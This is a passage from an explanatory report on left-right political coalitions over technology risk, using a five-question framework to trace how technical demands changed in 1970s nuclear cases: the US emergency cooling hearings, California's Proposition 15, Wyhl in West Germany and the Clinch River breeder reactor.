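# Left-right coalitions on technology risk and what became of their technical demands

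## How a broad coalition might sharpen or blur a technical demand

Campaigns about a technology's risks sometimes bring together people from the political left and right who agree on little else. In the United States, environmentalists and budget conservatives helped to end federal funding for the Clinch River breeder reactor, a planned nuclear plant, in 1983. Similar alliances have formed over tobacco, human cloning, genetically modified food, government surveillance and children's safety online, and in 2025 and 2026 over bills to test the most capable AI models. Many such campaigns begin with a fairly specific demand on the technology's makers or users, but that demand may change considerably as different organisations sign on and legislators turn it into a bill, whether or not the bill passes.

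A left-right coalition is an alliance on one issue between groups or politicians from the political left and right. "Bipartisan" is a broader term, since it means only that members of both parties voted for something. Two centrist senators from different parties can produce a bipartisan bill without working with an ideological opponent.

A technical demand is a demand that a technology meet a stated requirement, such as a test, a limit on some quantity, a design rule, or a legal standard that officials must satisfy before they get access to data. A ban can contain a technical demand if its text defines exactly which procedure it forbids. A demand to stop funding the technology is not a technical demand, although a coalition may well end up asking for that instead.

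Preemption, which comes up often in American cases, means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Firms that face many different state rules often want it, so a coalition can offer preemption to win their support, but can then lose partners who would rather keep the state laws.

### Five questions

People can argue for a long time about whether a demand is precise, so the same five questions apply to every case: what the demand covers, what somebody has to test or measure, who does it, what counts as passing, and what happens on failure. For example, an invented campaign about fires in home batteries might use the slogan "make home batteries safe", which nearly everyone can support. With an engineer on its staff, the campaign might ask for something more like the right-hand column.

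| Question | "Make home batteries safe" | A demand with all five answers |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Home batteries, of any size or kind | Lithium battery packs for household use that store more than 2 kilowatt-hours |
| What must somebody test or measure? | Not stated | Whether fire spreads from one cell to the rest after a technician overheats that cell |
| Who does it? | Not stated | A laboratory with a federal licence and no financial tie to the maker |
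| What counts as passing? | "Safe" | In ten trials out of ten, no flame leaves the casing within an hour |
| What happens on failure? | Not stated | The maker may not sell the model until a changed version passes |

The questions also apply to rules that don't involve a laboratory. For a surveillance rule, the answers might be the kind of data, the facts an agent must show, the judge who reviews them, the standard of proof, and a ban on using anything gathered without approval.

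The check covers only how precise a demand is, and a precise demand can still be a bad one. Ten trials may be too few, and overheating a single cell may not reproduce the way most real fires start. Demands are often only partly precise. For example, a bill may give a named agency two years to choose the pass mark without saying what the mark should be.

Each case has three stages to compare: the demand before the coalition formed, the common text (the letter, declaration or bill that the whole coalition backed), and the law or other outcome. Across these stages a demand may stay the same, gain detail or disappear. It may also change in other ways that need their own names.

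Dilution means that a demand keeps its subject but no longer answers some of the five questions. The battery campaign would dilute its demand by settling for a law under which makers "shall take reasonable steps to prevent fires". Substitution means that a different demand, one that more partners can accept, replaces the original, such as a warning label on the box instead of a fire test. The label rule may be exact down to the size of the type, so a reader who looks only for vague wording will miss the change. Bundling means that the partners attach unrelated or broader measures to the demand to win or keep support. The fire test might be part of a bill that also restricts imports or preempts stricter state rules. Its wording could stay the same, but it would pass or fail with the rest of the bill.

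### Why unlike partners might change the text

At worst, a broad coalition demands only the least that all its partners accept. Any partner can refuse to sign, so every clause must be acceptable to the most reluctant one. Suppose one group insists on a pass mark of at least eight trials in ten and another will accept nothing above seven. They cannot agree on a number, but both could sign a demand for "rigorous testing". De Bruycker and Beyers (2015) suspected that mixed coalitions might similarly rest on compromise positions without a clear policy view, in *When politics makes strange bedfellows*, a conference draft on alliances between business groups and non-governmental organisations in the European Union. They gave this as one reason why such coalitions are hard to form, but did not test it.

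Some groups may also be thinking beyond the current issue. *The Logic of Brokerage* (Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of roughly 2,000 interest groups in seven European countries and finds that over 40% put time into building networks with organisations whose interests conflict with theirs. It argues that a group may accept less on one issue in return for a say in later ones. The paper distinguishes this steady contact from a one-off alliance of unlikely partners, but a lobbyist who does both has a reason to drop an awkward clause.

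A broad coalition might also sharpen a demand, because partners who distrust each other have a motive to write things down. If a progressive group fears the officials a conservative president would appoint, and a conservative group fears the reverse, neither should want a law that leaves the pass mark to whoever runs the agency next. Different partners may also bring different knowledge. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), the political scientist Maraam Dwidar argues that coalitions of different types of organisation pool their information and so give agencies better-informed proposals. Dwidar has in mind partners such as a company and an advocacy group, and contrasts their differences with the divisive ones that partisanship brings.

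Another argument is that unlikely allies should win more often. When groups that normally fight each other ask for the same thing, a legislator can infer that the proposal has support well beyond one faction and that voting for it carries less risk. But this does not predict what they win, and it is quite possible for a coalition to succeed more often with a vaguer text.

The best-known theory of unlikely allies comes from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle recalls that when he reviewed proposed regulations for the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, he was somewhat surprised to find that industry representatives occasionally feared losing costly rules. He illustrates the theory with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they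 shut down the competition for a day. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the details of a rule usually win over the bootleggers, while the Baptists may care most about the broader principle. For instance, bootleggers would have no use for a limit on Sunday drinking, since they only want less competition.

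Yandle's favourite example from the 1970s is the scrubber rule in the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install equipment that removes sulfur from its exhaust, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. Interests tied to high-sulfur eastern coal welcomed the rule, and so did most environmental groups. Miners of low-sulfur western coal did not, because new plants that bought their coal would still have to pay for scrubbers. The rule does rather well on the five questions, since it is clear which plants it covers and what equipment an inspector should look for. But a limit on the sulfur leaving the chimney would have been just as precise and would have let each plant choose how to comply. Yandle's theory therefore predicts that a coalition can produce a precise rule whose precision serves one of the partners, a possibility that the simple contrast between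 sharp and blurred leaves out.

Yandle gives examples of his theory but doesn't count the cases in which it failed. By 1999 the theory covered owls, ethanol and the Kyoto climate treaty, and Yandle wrote of bootleggers and Baptists that "they are everywhere", which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. The theory is also about moral campaigners and firms, but some left-right coalitions include no firm with a stake in the rule, only two groups of moral campaigners with different moral arguments.

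### What researchers have measured

Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) tested whether more diverse coalitions are more likely to attain their policy preferences, using 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diversity meant the mix of societal and economic interests in a coalition, as when business associations team up with NGOs. Whether diversity helped depended on "advocacy salience", roughly how much attention an issue gets among lobbyists. More diverse coalitions did significantly better on prominent issues but were less successful on issues that got little attention.

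Junk's explanation is that when an issue attracts many lobbyists, policymakers worry more about the repercussions of a decision without broad support, and coalition partners have more reason to overcome the difficulties of working together. On a quiet issue, those difficulties remain and the signal of broad support matters less. Lobbyists' attention is not quite the same as public attention, though the two probably tend to rise together in disputes over a frightening technology.

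Evidence on partners from opposite political camps is less encouraging. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied the comments that groups co-signed on nearly 350 rules that American federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that mixed types of organisation, but not those of bipartisan coalitions, which Dwidar defines as combining Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Rifle Association. This is the finding closest to left-right coalitions, but the data may include few alliances that span left and right. In the Niskanen Center interview, Dwidar says that most of the coalitions were largely nonpartisan, or joined nonpartisan groups to partisans of only one side.

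Dwidar also found that coalitions have more influence when salience is low. This can be consistent with Junk's result, because Junk compared diverse coalitions with uniform ones at a given level of attention, while Dwidar's finding is about coalitions in general, which meet fewer opponents when few people are watching. A companion article, Dwidar's *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021), examined how groups that represent women, people of color, Native nations and the poor advocate for their most disadvantaged constituents. In that study, influence was associated with organisational diversity and money, but not with working in a coalition by itself.

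Business groups and NGOs seem more likely to join forces on issues the public cares about, which makes it harder to tell what their coalitions achieve. *Lobbying makes (strange) bedfellows* (Beyers and De Bruycker, 2017) draws on 143 interviews with lobbyists about 72 European Commission policies. In 55% of the interviews the lobbyist's group had joined a coalition, but in only ten (7%) did that coalition include both business groups and NGOs. The estimated chance of joining a mixed coalition was close to zero in the policy areas the public hardly cared about and 45% in those it cared about most. If mixed coalitions do well, public attention may therefore explain part of their success. However, ten interviews are little evidence, and a 2015 draft by De Bruycker and Beyers, based on the same set of interviews, counted 16 groups in mixed coalitions and found no significant effect of media coverage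 on them, whereas the published article does find one.

One of those mixed alliances did make an exact joint demand. The European Environmental Bureau, an NGO, and associations of electronics producers asked that member states, not producers, stay responsible for meeting collection targets for electrical waste, and they succeeded. Their demand settled one of the five questions, who does it, in a way that suited the producers very well, which fits the pattern Yandle described.

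Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (2025), reviewed 80 articles from 1985 to 2023 and noted that prominent studies find coalitions more influential while others find them less so. The findings conflict partly because studies define "coalition" differently. In 12 of the articles it means everyone who takes the same side, in 59 it means a set of groups that coordinate their activity, and in 6 it means a formal organisation. Left-right coalitions, in the sense of working alliances, fit the definition used in the 59. The evidence is more consistent on why groups join a coalition. They are more likely to join when an issue is prominent and contested, and when third parties act as brokers. Political closeness between groups predicted an alliance in only 7 of the 11 tests that the reviewers counted.

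California has many more cases under the loosest of these definitions. Committee staff there list the groups that wrote in for or against each bill. Among 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018, those with larger or more varied support passed more often, although the advantage of having both was smaller than the two separate advantages added together. When the supporters had a long record of taking the same side, variety was still associated with passage, but size mostly was not. These are only associations, because groups choose which bills to back and may bring in more partners when a bill is in trouble.

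Nearly all of this work measures whether groups got what they asked for, which is a poor guide to how precise their demand stayed. A campaign that asked for "safe batteries" and won a law in those words would count as a complete success. So would a campaign that dropped a fire test from its demands to bring in a partner and then won everything the coalition asked for, if the researcher measures success against the coalition's position. Whether a bill passed is an even rougher measure, since amendments can remove the clause its first supporters cared about before it passes.

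Dwidar's method comes closest to filling the gap. Dwidar told the Niskanen Center that agencies often copy suggested wording directly from a comment into the final rule. Dwidar therefore stripped headings, footnotes and word endings from both documents, ran plagiarism-detection software on them, and counted the matching phrases. Because quotations from the agency's own draft could have inflated the scores, Dwidar deleted them by hand from about 225 comments, and the new scores correlated with the old at about 0.92. The method detects small changes, which matter because five extra words can decide whether a regulation outlaws some form of discrimination. It shows that a coalition's exact wording can end up in a binding rule, but not what the partners traded away before they signed the comment. It also scores a vague passage as highly as an exact one of the same length.

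### What a comparison of cases cannot settle

Reading the successive texts of particular campaigns shows what these studies leave out, but the cases are few and not a random sample. A campaign tends to leave a good record because the alliance was unusual or the fight was long. Coalitions that failed quietly are mostly missing, and Junk's results suggest that diverse coalitions fare differently on issues that get little public attention.

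If a demand grew vaguer after new partners joined a campaign, the partners may have caused the change. But the scientific evidence may also have shifted, or a sponsor may have cut whatever would lose votes. No one can rerun the campaign without its coalition to find out. Dated drafts help a little, since a pass mark removed before the new partners arrived was probably not removed because of them. Where a campaign from one political side made a similar demand about the same technology, comparing the two helps more.

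A demand that the coalition kept precise can still become vague later, when a legislature loosens the text or an agency turns the statute into working rules. Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist who appears in the same Niskanen Center programme, says the Food and Drug Administration took about six years to put into effect a requirement that restaurant menus list calories. Potter also studied federal rules from 1995 to 2014 and found that agencies write longer and less readable rules when interest groups are watching closely and the courts are likely to step in. A dense rule may still be exact, but its density makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a demand survived.

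Treating the three stages separately at least helps show when a demand lost its detail. If the coalition's common text was exact and the statute was loose, the detail was lost in the legislature. Even then, the coalition may have contributed, because its members sometimes agree to a cut to stay united.

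## Reactor safety tests: three demands for proof in the 1970s

Several campaigns over nuclear power in the 1970s demanded evidence that a reactor's safety equipment would work in an accident, or a design that did not depend on luck if that equipment failed. They are a useful comparison for later coalitions, which often had to bargain over whether to ask for a test at all. American scientists demanded proof in federal hearings on emergency cooling, and Californian campaigners put a similar demand on the ballot in 1976. The only left-right coalition of the three was at Wyhl in West Germany, where conservative winegrowers and left-wing students fought a planned reactor in the same years.

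### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split uranium atoms in its fuel are still decaying. Water normally carries this heat away. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the emergency core cooling system must flood the core again within a minute or so, before the metal tubes around the fuel, known as cladding, overheat and burst. If the system fails, the core begins to melt within minutes.

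The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had long counted on the containment building to hold whatever a melted core released. But reactors grew faster than their containment buildings, and in 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that containment might fail if emergency cooling failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. The NRC's account, *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, describes the finding as a milestone because protecting the public now depended heavily on a cooling system that few experiments had examined.

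Engineers had designed the emergency cooling system mostly with simplified computer models. Between November 1970 and March 1971, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, researchers at the AEC's Idaho test site checked the models with a simulated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water left through the break without reaching the core. The apparatus differed from a real reactor in too many ways to show that a real system would fail. But the computer programs had not predicted the result, and the AEC relied on such programs to judge every commercial plant.

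The Union of Concerned Scientists, which grew out of a 1969 protest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) against the misuse of technology, made the tests national news in July 1971. Its main spokesmen on the subject were Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties who had started by asking questions about the licence for the Pilgrim plant near Boston. By then the AEC had issued "interim acceptance criteria", limits that a plant's calculated performance had to meet. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a book chapter from the mid-1970s, says that every reactor in operation or up for licensing could already satisfy them.

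The scientists called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless" and objected that the AEC's calculations assumed the core would keep its shape during an accident. In experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, however, fuel rods had swollen, buckled and ruptured at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak. Kendall estimated from the Oak Ridge data that about 85% of the rods could swell enough to block 70 to 100% of a cooling channel. The laboratory's associate director told the AEC that Kendall had used the data properly, within the limits of their accuracy. The AEC had stopped funding those experiments in June 1971, soon after the troublesome results began to appear.

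To avoid arguing the matter again for each plant, the AEC held national hearings from January 1972. They took up 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The four American reactor manufacturers and a consortium of eighteen utilities faced the Consolidated National Intervenors, an alliance of sixty citizens' groups. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) describes the Union of Concerned Scientists as the alliance's technical arm. Much of the alliance's best evidence came from the AEC's own specialists. Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared doubts about the criteria. Robert Colmar of the AEC staff called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". Another staff member, Norman Lauben, testified that cooling systems that passed might fail to prevent a meltdown if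 one variable in the programs were 20% lower, a difference that others put within the uncertainty of measurement.

In their closing statement, Kendall and Ford argued that nobody understood the cooling systems well enough from experiments to justify the criteria, and that the AEC therefore had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors. In effect, they wanted realistic experiments before licensing. Three of the manufacturers wanted the criteria weakened, while General Electric could accept them as they stood.

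The AEC issued its final rule on 28 December 1973, and the main limits are still in force. As set out in the federal code, in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, a plant's owner must calculate what would happen after pipe breaks of different sizes, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. The results have to meet five criteria:

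- The cladding gets no hotter than 2,200°F.
- Oxidation nowhere consumes more than 17% of the cladding's thickness.
- The reaction between cladding and steam produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the metal around the fuel reacted.
- The core keeps a shape that water can cool.
- The system goes on removing heat for as long as the fuel's radioactivity requires.

The limits on temperature and oxidation are connected because zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, reacts with steam at very high temperatures. The reaction gives off more heat, releases hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle, so the tubes may shatter when cold water arrives.

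The hearings made the rule more exact, since the interim criteria had allowed 2,300°F and had addressed brittleness without a numerical limit. The NRC history calls the changes small but important. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advised the AEC, thought the staff's proposal improved on the interim criteria but said that some sections still needed interpretation. Kendall called the proposed changes largely "cosmetic". The rule set an exact temperature limit, but a plant passed if an approved calculation gave a lower temperature, and Kendall's complaint was that nobody had checked such calculations against a realistic accident.

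The AEC had not waited for the outcome either, and in autumn 1972 it told its local licensing boards to disregard the cooling issue and proceed with 17 new plants. The critics also lost in court. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld the Pilgrim licence (Environmental Law Reporter, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*, 1974). A year later the same court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. NRC*, 1975).

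Larger experiments came later. *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, an online history of reactor safety, describes a test reactor in Idaho with a core of 50 megawatts, compared with about 3,000 in a commercial plant. Its operators ran their first nuclear test of a large pipe break in December 1978 and had completed 43 tests in all by the end of 1982. The results suggested that the calculation method that came out of the hearings overstated the danger. Kendall and Ford were therefore right that evidence was missing, but the later evidence mostly supported the regulators. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 exposed a different gap, since none of the five criteria dealt with what operators might do. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut the flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

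Specialists still argue about the limits. Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution*, explain that the limits on temperature and oxidation were stand-ins for what regulators wanted, a core that water could still cool. They trace the separate criterion about the core's shape to a wish to guard against unforeseen failures. In 2022 Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that rupture, 1% after a small break and 10% after a large one. The NRC refused in *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) because it preferred an approach based on risk estimates.

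The campaign behind the hearings was narrow. A few scientists, an economics graduate and the lawyer Myron Cherry ran it on behalf of local groups that were already contesting reactors. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader joined in January 1973, after studying the record. The closest the campaign had to a conservative ally was Senator Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican who tried in 1972 to move safety research out of the AEC division that also developed new reactors. Baker, whose state included Oak Ridge, acted as a member of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, not as a partner of the campaign. Kendall did not need any organised group on the right to agree to his wording.

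### Proposition 15 in California

Ford and Kendall also testified in California, where a demand much like theirs went to voters as Proposition 15 on 8 June 1976. The initiative called for comprehensive testing of substantially similar systems in actual operation to show that every safety system worked, including emergency core cooling. It also called for proof that the industry could store and dispose of its waste safely. The legislature would judge the evidence with help from an advisory group and public hearings, and approval would need a two-thirds vote in each house. If the legislature did not give its approval within five years, existing plants would have to cut their output by 10% a year.

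The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, capped total compensation for a nuclear accident at $560 million. Under a separate clause of Proposition 15, unless Congress lifted the cap or the operators waived it and assured full compensation, nobody could build a new plant after one year and existing plants could run at no more than 60% of their licensed power. The clause resembles bundling, but there is little sign that the sponsors added it to bring in a partner, and Nader saw full compensation and proof of safety as one argument. In his column *A Down-Home Review of Power*, he wanted the industry both to prove its safety claims and to give up its limit on liability to injured people. But the clause would have taken effect years before any test result was due, so the campaign had to defend an early restriction unrelated to testing.

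The supporters came mainly from environmental and consumer groups, along with some scientists further to the left, and seem to have had no sizeable conservative wing. *Nuclear Power* (Brown, FitzGerald and colleagues, 1976) reprinted a campaign pamphlet by members of Science for the People, a radical scientists' organisation. The campaign also gained three General Electric engineers, who resigned in February 1976 over reactor safety. Utilities and manufacturers paid for much of the opposition, with contributions from companies such as General Motors and Westinghouse. The opposition also had technical support, including the *California Scientists' and Engineers Statement on Proposition 15*, which argued that the measure would harm the public interest during an energy crisis.

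Much of the argument was about whether the measure required a genuine test. Supporters said they wanted reasonable safeguards, while opponents called it a disguised moratorium, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) recounts. The opponents had a good case, because the measure described the kind of test in some detail but set no technical pass mark and left approval to a legislative vote. In the 40-seat state senate, 14 members could have blocked approval whatever the experiments found. Opponents also pointed out that a company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a full-scale test, pass it, and then face a lawsuit demanding a different one. A numerical limit like the AEC's would have met this objection, but supporters did not trust the AEC's numbers.

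Proposition 15 lost by 67.5% to 32.5%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. *California's Proposition 15*, by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, concluded that voters had found the measure too drastic. But the company had opposed it, and the "no" campaign had emphasized the risk of higher bills and lost jobs if plants closed. Similar measures failed in six other states in November 1976.

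Days before the vote, the legislature passed milder laws that gave voters an alternative to the initiative. One barred new nuclear plants until the state's Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level waste. It did not cover existing plants or emergency cooling. This is substitution as the report uses the term, since a condition about waste replaced a test of safety equipment, but legislators made the change to defeat the initiative, not to hold a coalition together.

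Pacific Gas and Electric challenged the waste law, and the case reached the US Supreme Court in 1983. The federal government controls radiation safety at nuclear plants, but states keep their traditional powers over whether a plant is needed and what it may cost. California argued that its reason was economic. If utilities had nowhere to send spent fuel, their storage pools could fill up and their plants might have to close, leaving customers to pay for replacement power. The Court accepted this and declined to look for a hidden motive. It also said that a state moratorium based on safety concerns would fall within the area reserved for the federal government. The sponsors of Proposition 15 had written it as a land-use law, which might have helped in court, but its central demand was openly about safety. If it had passed, the courts could well have struck down the testing clause as preempted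 by federal law.

The waste condition that replaced the safety test therefore lasted because it was not itself a safety test. It still applied to new plants when campaigners tried to extend it to the Diablo Canyon plant, according to Ballotpedia's *California Nuclear Waste Regulation Initiative (2016)*. In 1976 California had three nuclear plants running, four under construction and 24 planned, according to the news article *Special Report*. Utilities finished the four and built none of the 24. The law was probably only part of the reason, since rising costs and slower growth in electricity use ended many projects in other states too.

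### Wyhl: winegrowers, students and a steel vessel

The state government of Baden-Württemberg, under the Christian Democrat Hans Filbinger, first planned a reactor at Breisach on the upper Rhine, then chose the nearby village of Wyhl instead. This is wine country, and most of its farmers voted for Filbinger's conservative party. They feared that vapour from the cooling towers would cause fog and reduce sunshine over the vineyards. Many also spoke of protecting their *Heimat*, roughly the home landscape and its community. Students and left-wing groups came from Freiburg, the nearest large city. One link between them and the farmers was the songwriter Walter Mossmann, whom *Anti AKW Bewegung* (2025) describes as a former member of the Socialist German Student League who supplied ideas and texts for the protest.

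In August 1974, 21 citizens' initiatives from Baden and from Alsace, across the French border, signed a joint declaration that they would occupy the sites if work began on the Wyhl reactor or on a lead factory planned on the French side at Marckolsheim. The declaration was the closest thing the coalition had to a common text, and it set no safety standard. Building work at Wyhl began in February 1975. Protesters occupied the site, police removed them two days later, and tens of thousands of people took it back that weekend. The law journal article *Aufstieg und Fall der Kernenergie in Deutschland* (2012) puts the occupation at nine months. It ended with talks, and in early 1976 the state and the utility agreed to hold off building while experts prepared further reports.

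Meanwhile, neighbouring municipalities and residents had sued. On 14 March 1977 the administrative court in Freiburg cancelled the construction permit because the design had no protection against a burst of the reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core. Emergency cooling is of little use in that accident, since a burst vessel cannot hold the water. The American rule of 1973 covers only breaks in pipes. The judges wanted an additional structure strong enough to contain the burst. German law allowed a permit only if the builder had taken the precautions that the state of science and technology required. The judges accepted that a burst was very unlikely but thought the possible damage so great that a low probability was not enough.

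Supporters of the ruling praised it for this. An essay in *Wehrt euch leistet Widerstand*, from the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, argued that the constitutional right to life forbids the state to include a risk to uninvolved people in its calculations and requires it to exclude the risk altogether. The weakness of this position is that no machine can fully meet it, since a shield might fail too and some accidents would remain possible with one in place. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on a different reactor, held that the law required protection up to the limits of "practical reason" and that citizens had to live with the uncertainty beyond them.

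The higher administrative court in Mannheim reversed the Freiburg judgment on 30 March 1982. It found that the quality of the steel, the manufacturing checks and regular inspections made a burst so improbable that the design did not need a shield. The Federal Administrative Court upheld this in 1985 and ruled that weighing such risks was mainly the licensing authority's job, which left judges less room to set technical requirements of their own.

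By then the utility had won in court but had no prospect of building. Tens of thousands of people had protested again after the 1982 ruling. In 1983 Filbinger's successor Lothar Späth, also a Christian Democrat, announced that the state would not need the plant before 1993. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than the planners expected, and a conservative government had little to gain from sending police against its own voters a second time. The utility formally gave up the project in the 1990s. It is hard to say how much each of these causes mattered, but the earlier ruling on the vessel helped mainly by stopping work for five years.

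### Who wrote the technical demands

The five questions show how differently the three demands were built.

| Question | US cooling rule (1973) | Proposition 15 (1976) | Freiburg ruling (1977) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Water-cooled power reactors, for pipe breaks of any size | Power reactors in California, including those already running | The Wyhl reactor, for a burst pressure vessel |
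| What must somebody test or measure? | Temperature, oxidation, hydrogen and lasting cooling, by calculation | Every safety system, in operation; also waste disposal | No test; the utility must add a protective structure |
| Who does it? | The plant's owner, with review by the regulator | Testers not fixed; the legislature judges | The utility, with review by the licensing authority and courts |
| What counts as passing? | 2,200°F, 17% and 1%, plus two criteria without numbers | A two-thirds vote in each house | A structure that would contain a burst |
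| What happens on failure? | The regulator may restrict operation | Output falls by 10% a year | No construction permit |

The American cooling rule gives the most detail on what counted as proof, but regulators wrote it, and the critics who had forced the hearings thought it measured the wrong thing. Kendall and Ford's demand was less exact. They could say precisely which assumptions in the AEC's calculations were false, but they never specified how large or realistic an experiment had to be before licensing could resume. Their sixty allied groups left the technical argument to them, so the size of the alliance did not force them to simplify it.

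At Wyhl the lawyers and experts had even more freedom to shape the technical demand. The winegrowers and students wanted no reactor, but a judge could not cancel a permit just because most people nearby opposed it. The lawyers had to point to a missing precaution that engineers considered feasible. Burst protection for the steel reactor vessel was a good candidate, since German engineers had already studied it for a reactor that the chemical company BASF wanted to build beside its works at Ludwigshafen. Because the technical demand came from the lawsuit, the partners never had to bargain over its wording. The coalition contributed plaintiffs, publicity and an occupied site. Its own demand, that no reactor be built, had no technical content, so it survived the reversal of 1982.

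This arrangement depended on experts willing to testify against the industry, and West Germany had few of them. In November 1977, eight months after the Freiburg ruling, people from the Wyhl movement helped found the Öko-Institut in Freiburg, a research institute meant to give citizens' groups their own scientific advice.

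## The Clinch River breeder reactor: a coalition built on cost

At Wyhl, winegrowers and left-wing students both opposed the reactor, and their lawyers dealt with the engineering. The campaign against the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee united left and right much more deliberately. Its opponents had worked out a detailed technical case by the late 1970s, but the coalition they formed in 1982 argued mainly about cost. The Senate refused further funding in October 1983, which ended the project.

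### Breeders and plutonium

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that ordinary reactors mostly run on. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which can turn into plutonium when it absorbs a neutron. Plutonium is also a reactor fuel. A breeder has a blanket of uranium-238 around its core, so it makes more plutonium than it uses. Operators then extract the plutonium from the used fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing. Breeding works best with fast neutrons, and water would slow them, so engineers usually cool a breeder with liquid sodium, a metal that can burn in air and reacts violently with water.

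Breeders appealed to engineers who expected uranium to run short. According to Catherine England's *The Clinch River Folly* (1982), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, scientists on the wartime atomic bomb project thought the world's uranium-235 could supply American electricity for only a year and a half. Breeding might have stretched that to between 75 and 150 years. Prospectors soon found far more uranium. But around 1970 the AEC expected the United States to have 1,000 reactors by 2000, nearly ten times the eventual number, and feared a new shortage. Congress authorised a demonstration breeder in 1970, and the AEC chose a design of about 375 megawatts, to be built near Oak Ridge.

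Plutonium was the critics' main worry because it is also a bomb material. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, told a House subcommittee that the reactor's fresh fuel would contain 13 to 25% plutonium and could be used in a bomb without any chemical processing (Cochran 1981, *Testimony of Thomas B. Cochran*). For a more powerful bomb, a group could separate 10 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one weapon, in three to seven days for $1–2 million. A reprocessing plant serving about 50 breeders would handle enough plutonium for more than 10,000 bombs a year. Cochran feared both theft and the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries.

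President Jimmy Carter shared that fear and tried to cancel the project in 1977. *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, lists his other reasons as a reduced need for breeders and the project's cost, small size and outdated design. Congress kept funding it, and Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, wanted to finish it.

### The case against the design

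The NRDC had been contesting the reactor's construction permit since 1975. Its most specific demand was for a reactor that could contain an accident in which the core melts and explodes, without releasing significant amounts of radioactivity. The designers of all five earlier American fast reactors had taken this type of accident into account, as Roisman and Cochran (1977) told senators in *Testimony of Anthony Z. Roisman and Thomas B. Cochran*.

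The NRC's staff at first seemed to agree. But in May 1976 they accepted the project's argument that the accident could be made so unlikely that the design need not cover it. The project could then leave out the core catcher, a structure under the reactor that holds molten fuel, although the French and German breeder programmes required one. The staff admitted that they could not put a number on the accident's probability.

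Both sides still thought the reactor vessel should withstand some explosion. The project proposed 660 megajoules and the NRC staff 1,200, or roughly 330 and 600 pounds of TNT. Cochran and Roisman, an NRDC lawyer, called the staff's limit arbitrary. The staff wrote only that the "great majority" of accidents should fall below it. Their computer programs could not model an explosion once the core had lost its shape. Critics had made a similar complaint about calculations in the emergency cooling hearings.

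Roisman and Cochran also had a leaked memorandum from 1973 by Burns and Roe, the engineering firm helping to design the plant. It said that officials had told the firm orally to ignore some of the regulators' general design requirements. The officials hoped to use the project to remove safety features that made commercial plants more expensive. The memorandum described the site as one of the worst ever chosen for a nuclear plant. In 1975 a senior vice president of the firm had told a public hearing that the design posed no greater risk than an ordinary reactor.

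By March 1981 Cochran was putting the economic argument against breeders ahead of the argument about plutonium. Construction accounts for about 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity and uranium for only about 10%, so a breeder that costs far more to build can hardly recover the difference by saving fuel. The French were building a large breeder for 2.3 times the price of an ordinary reactor and hoped to reduce the ratio to 1.75. Even at 1.75, Cochran calculated, uranium would have to rise from $25–30 a pound to more than $150 before breeders could compete. The extra $900 million for a single breeder would buy two and a half times the uranium that an ordinary reactor uses in its lifetime.

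Cochran supported this with a 1977 free-market critique of the breeder by David Stockman, who was then a Republican congressman and became Reagan's budget director in 1981. An environmental group was therefore using a conservative's argument a year before the coalition existed.

### Why the coalition put cost first

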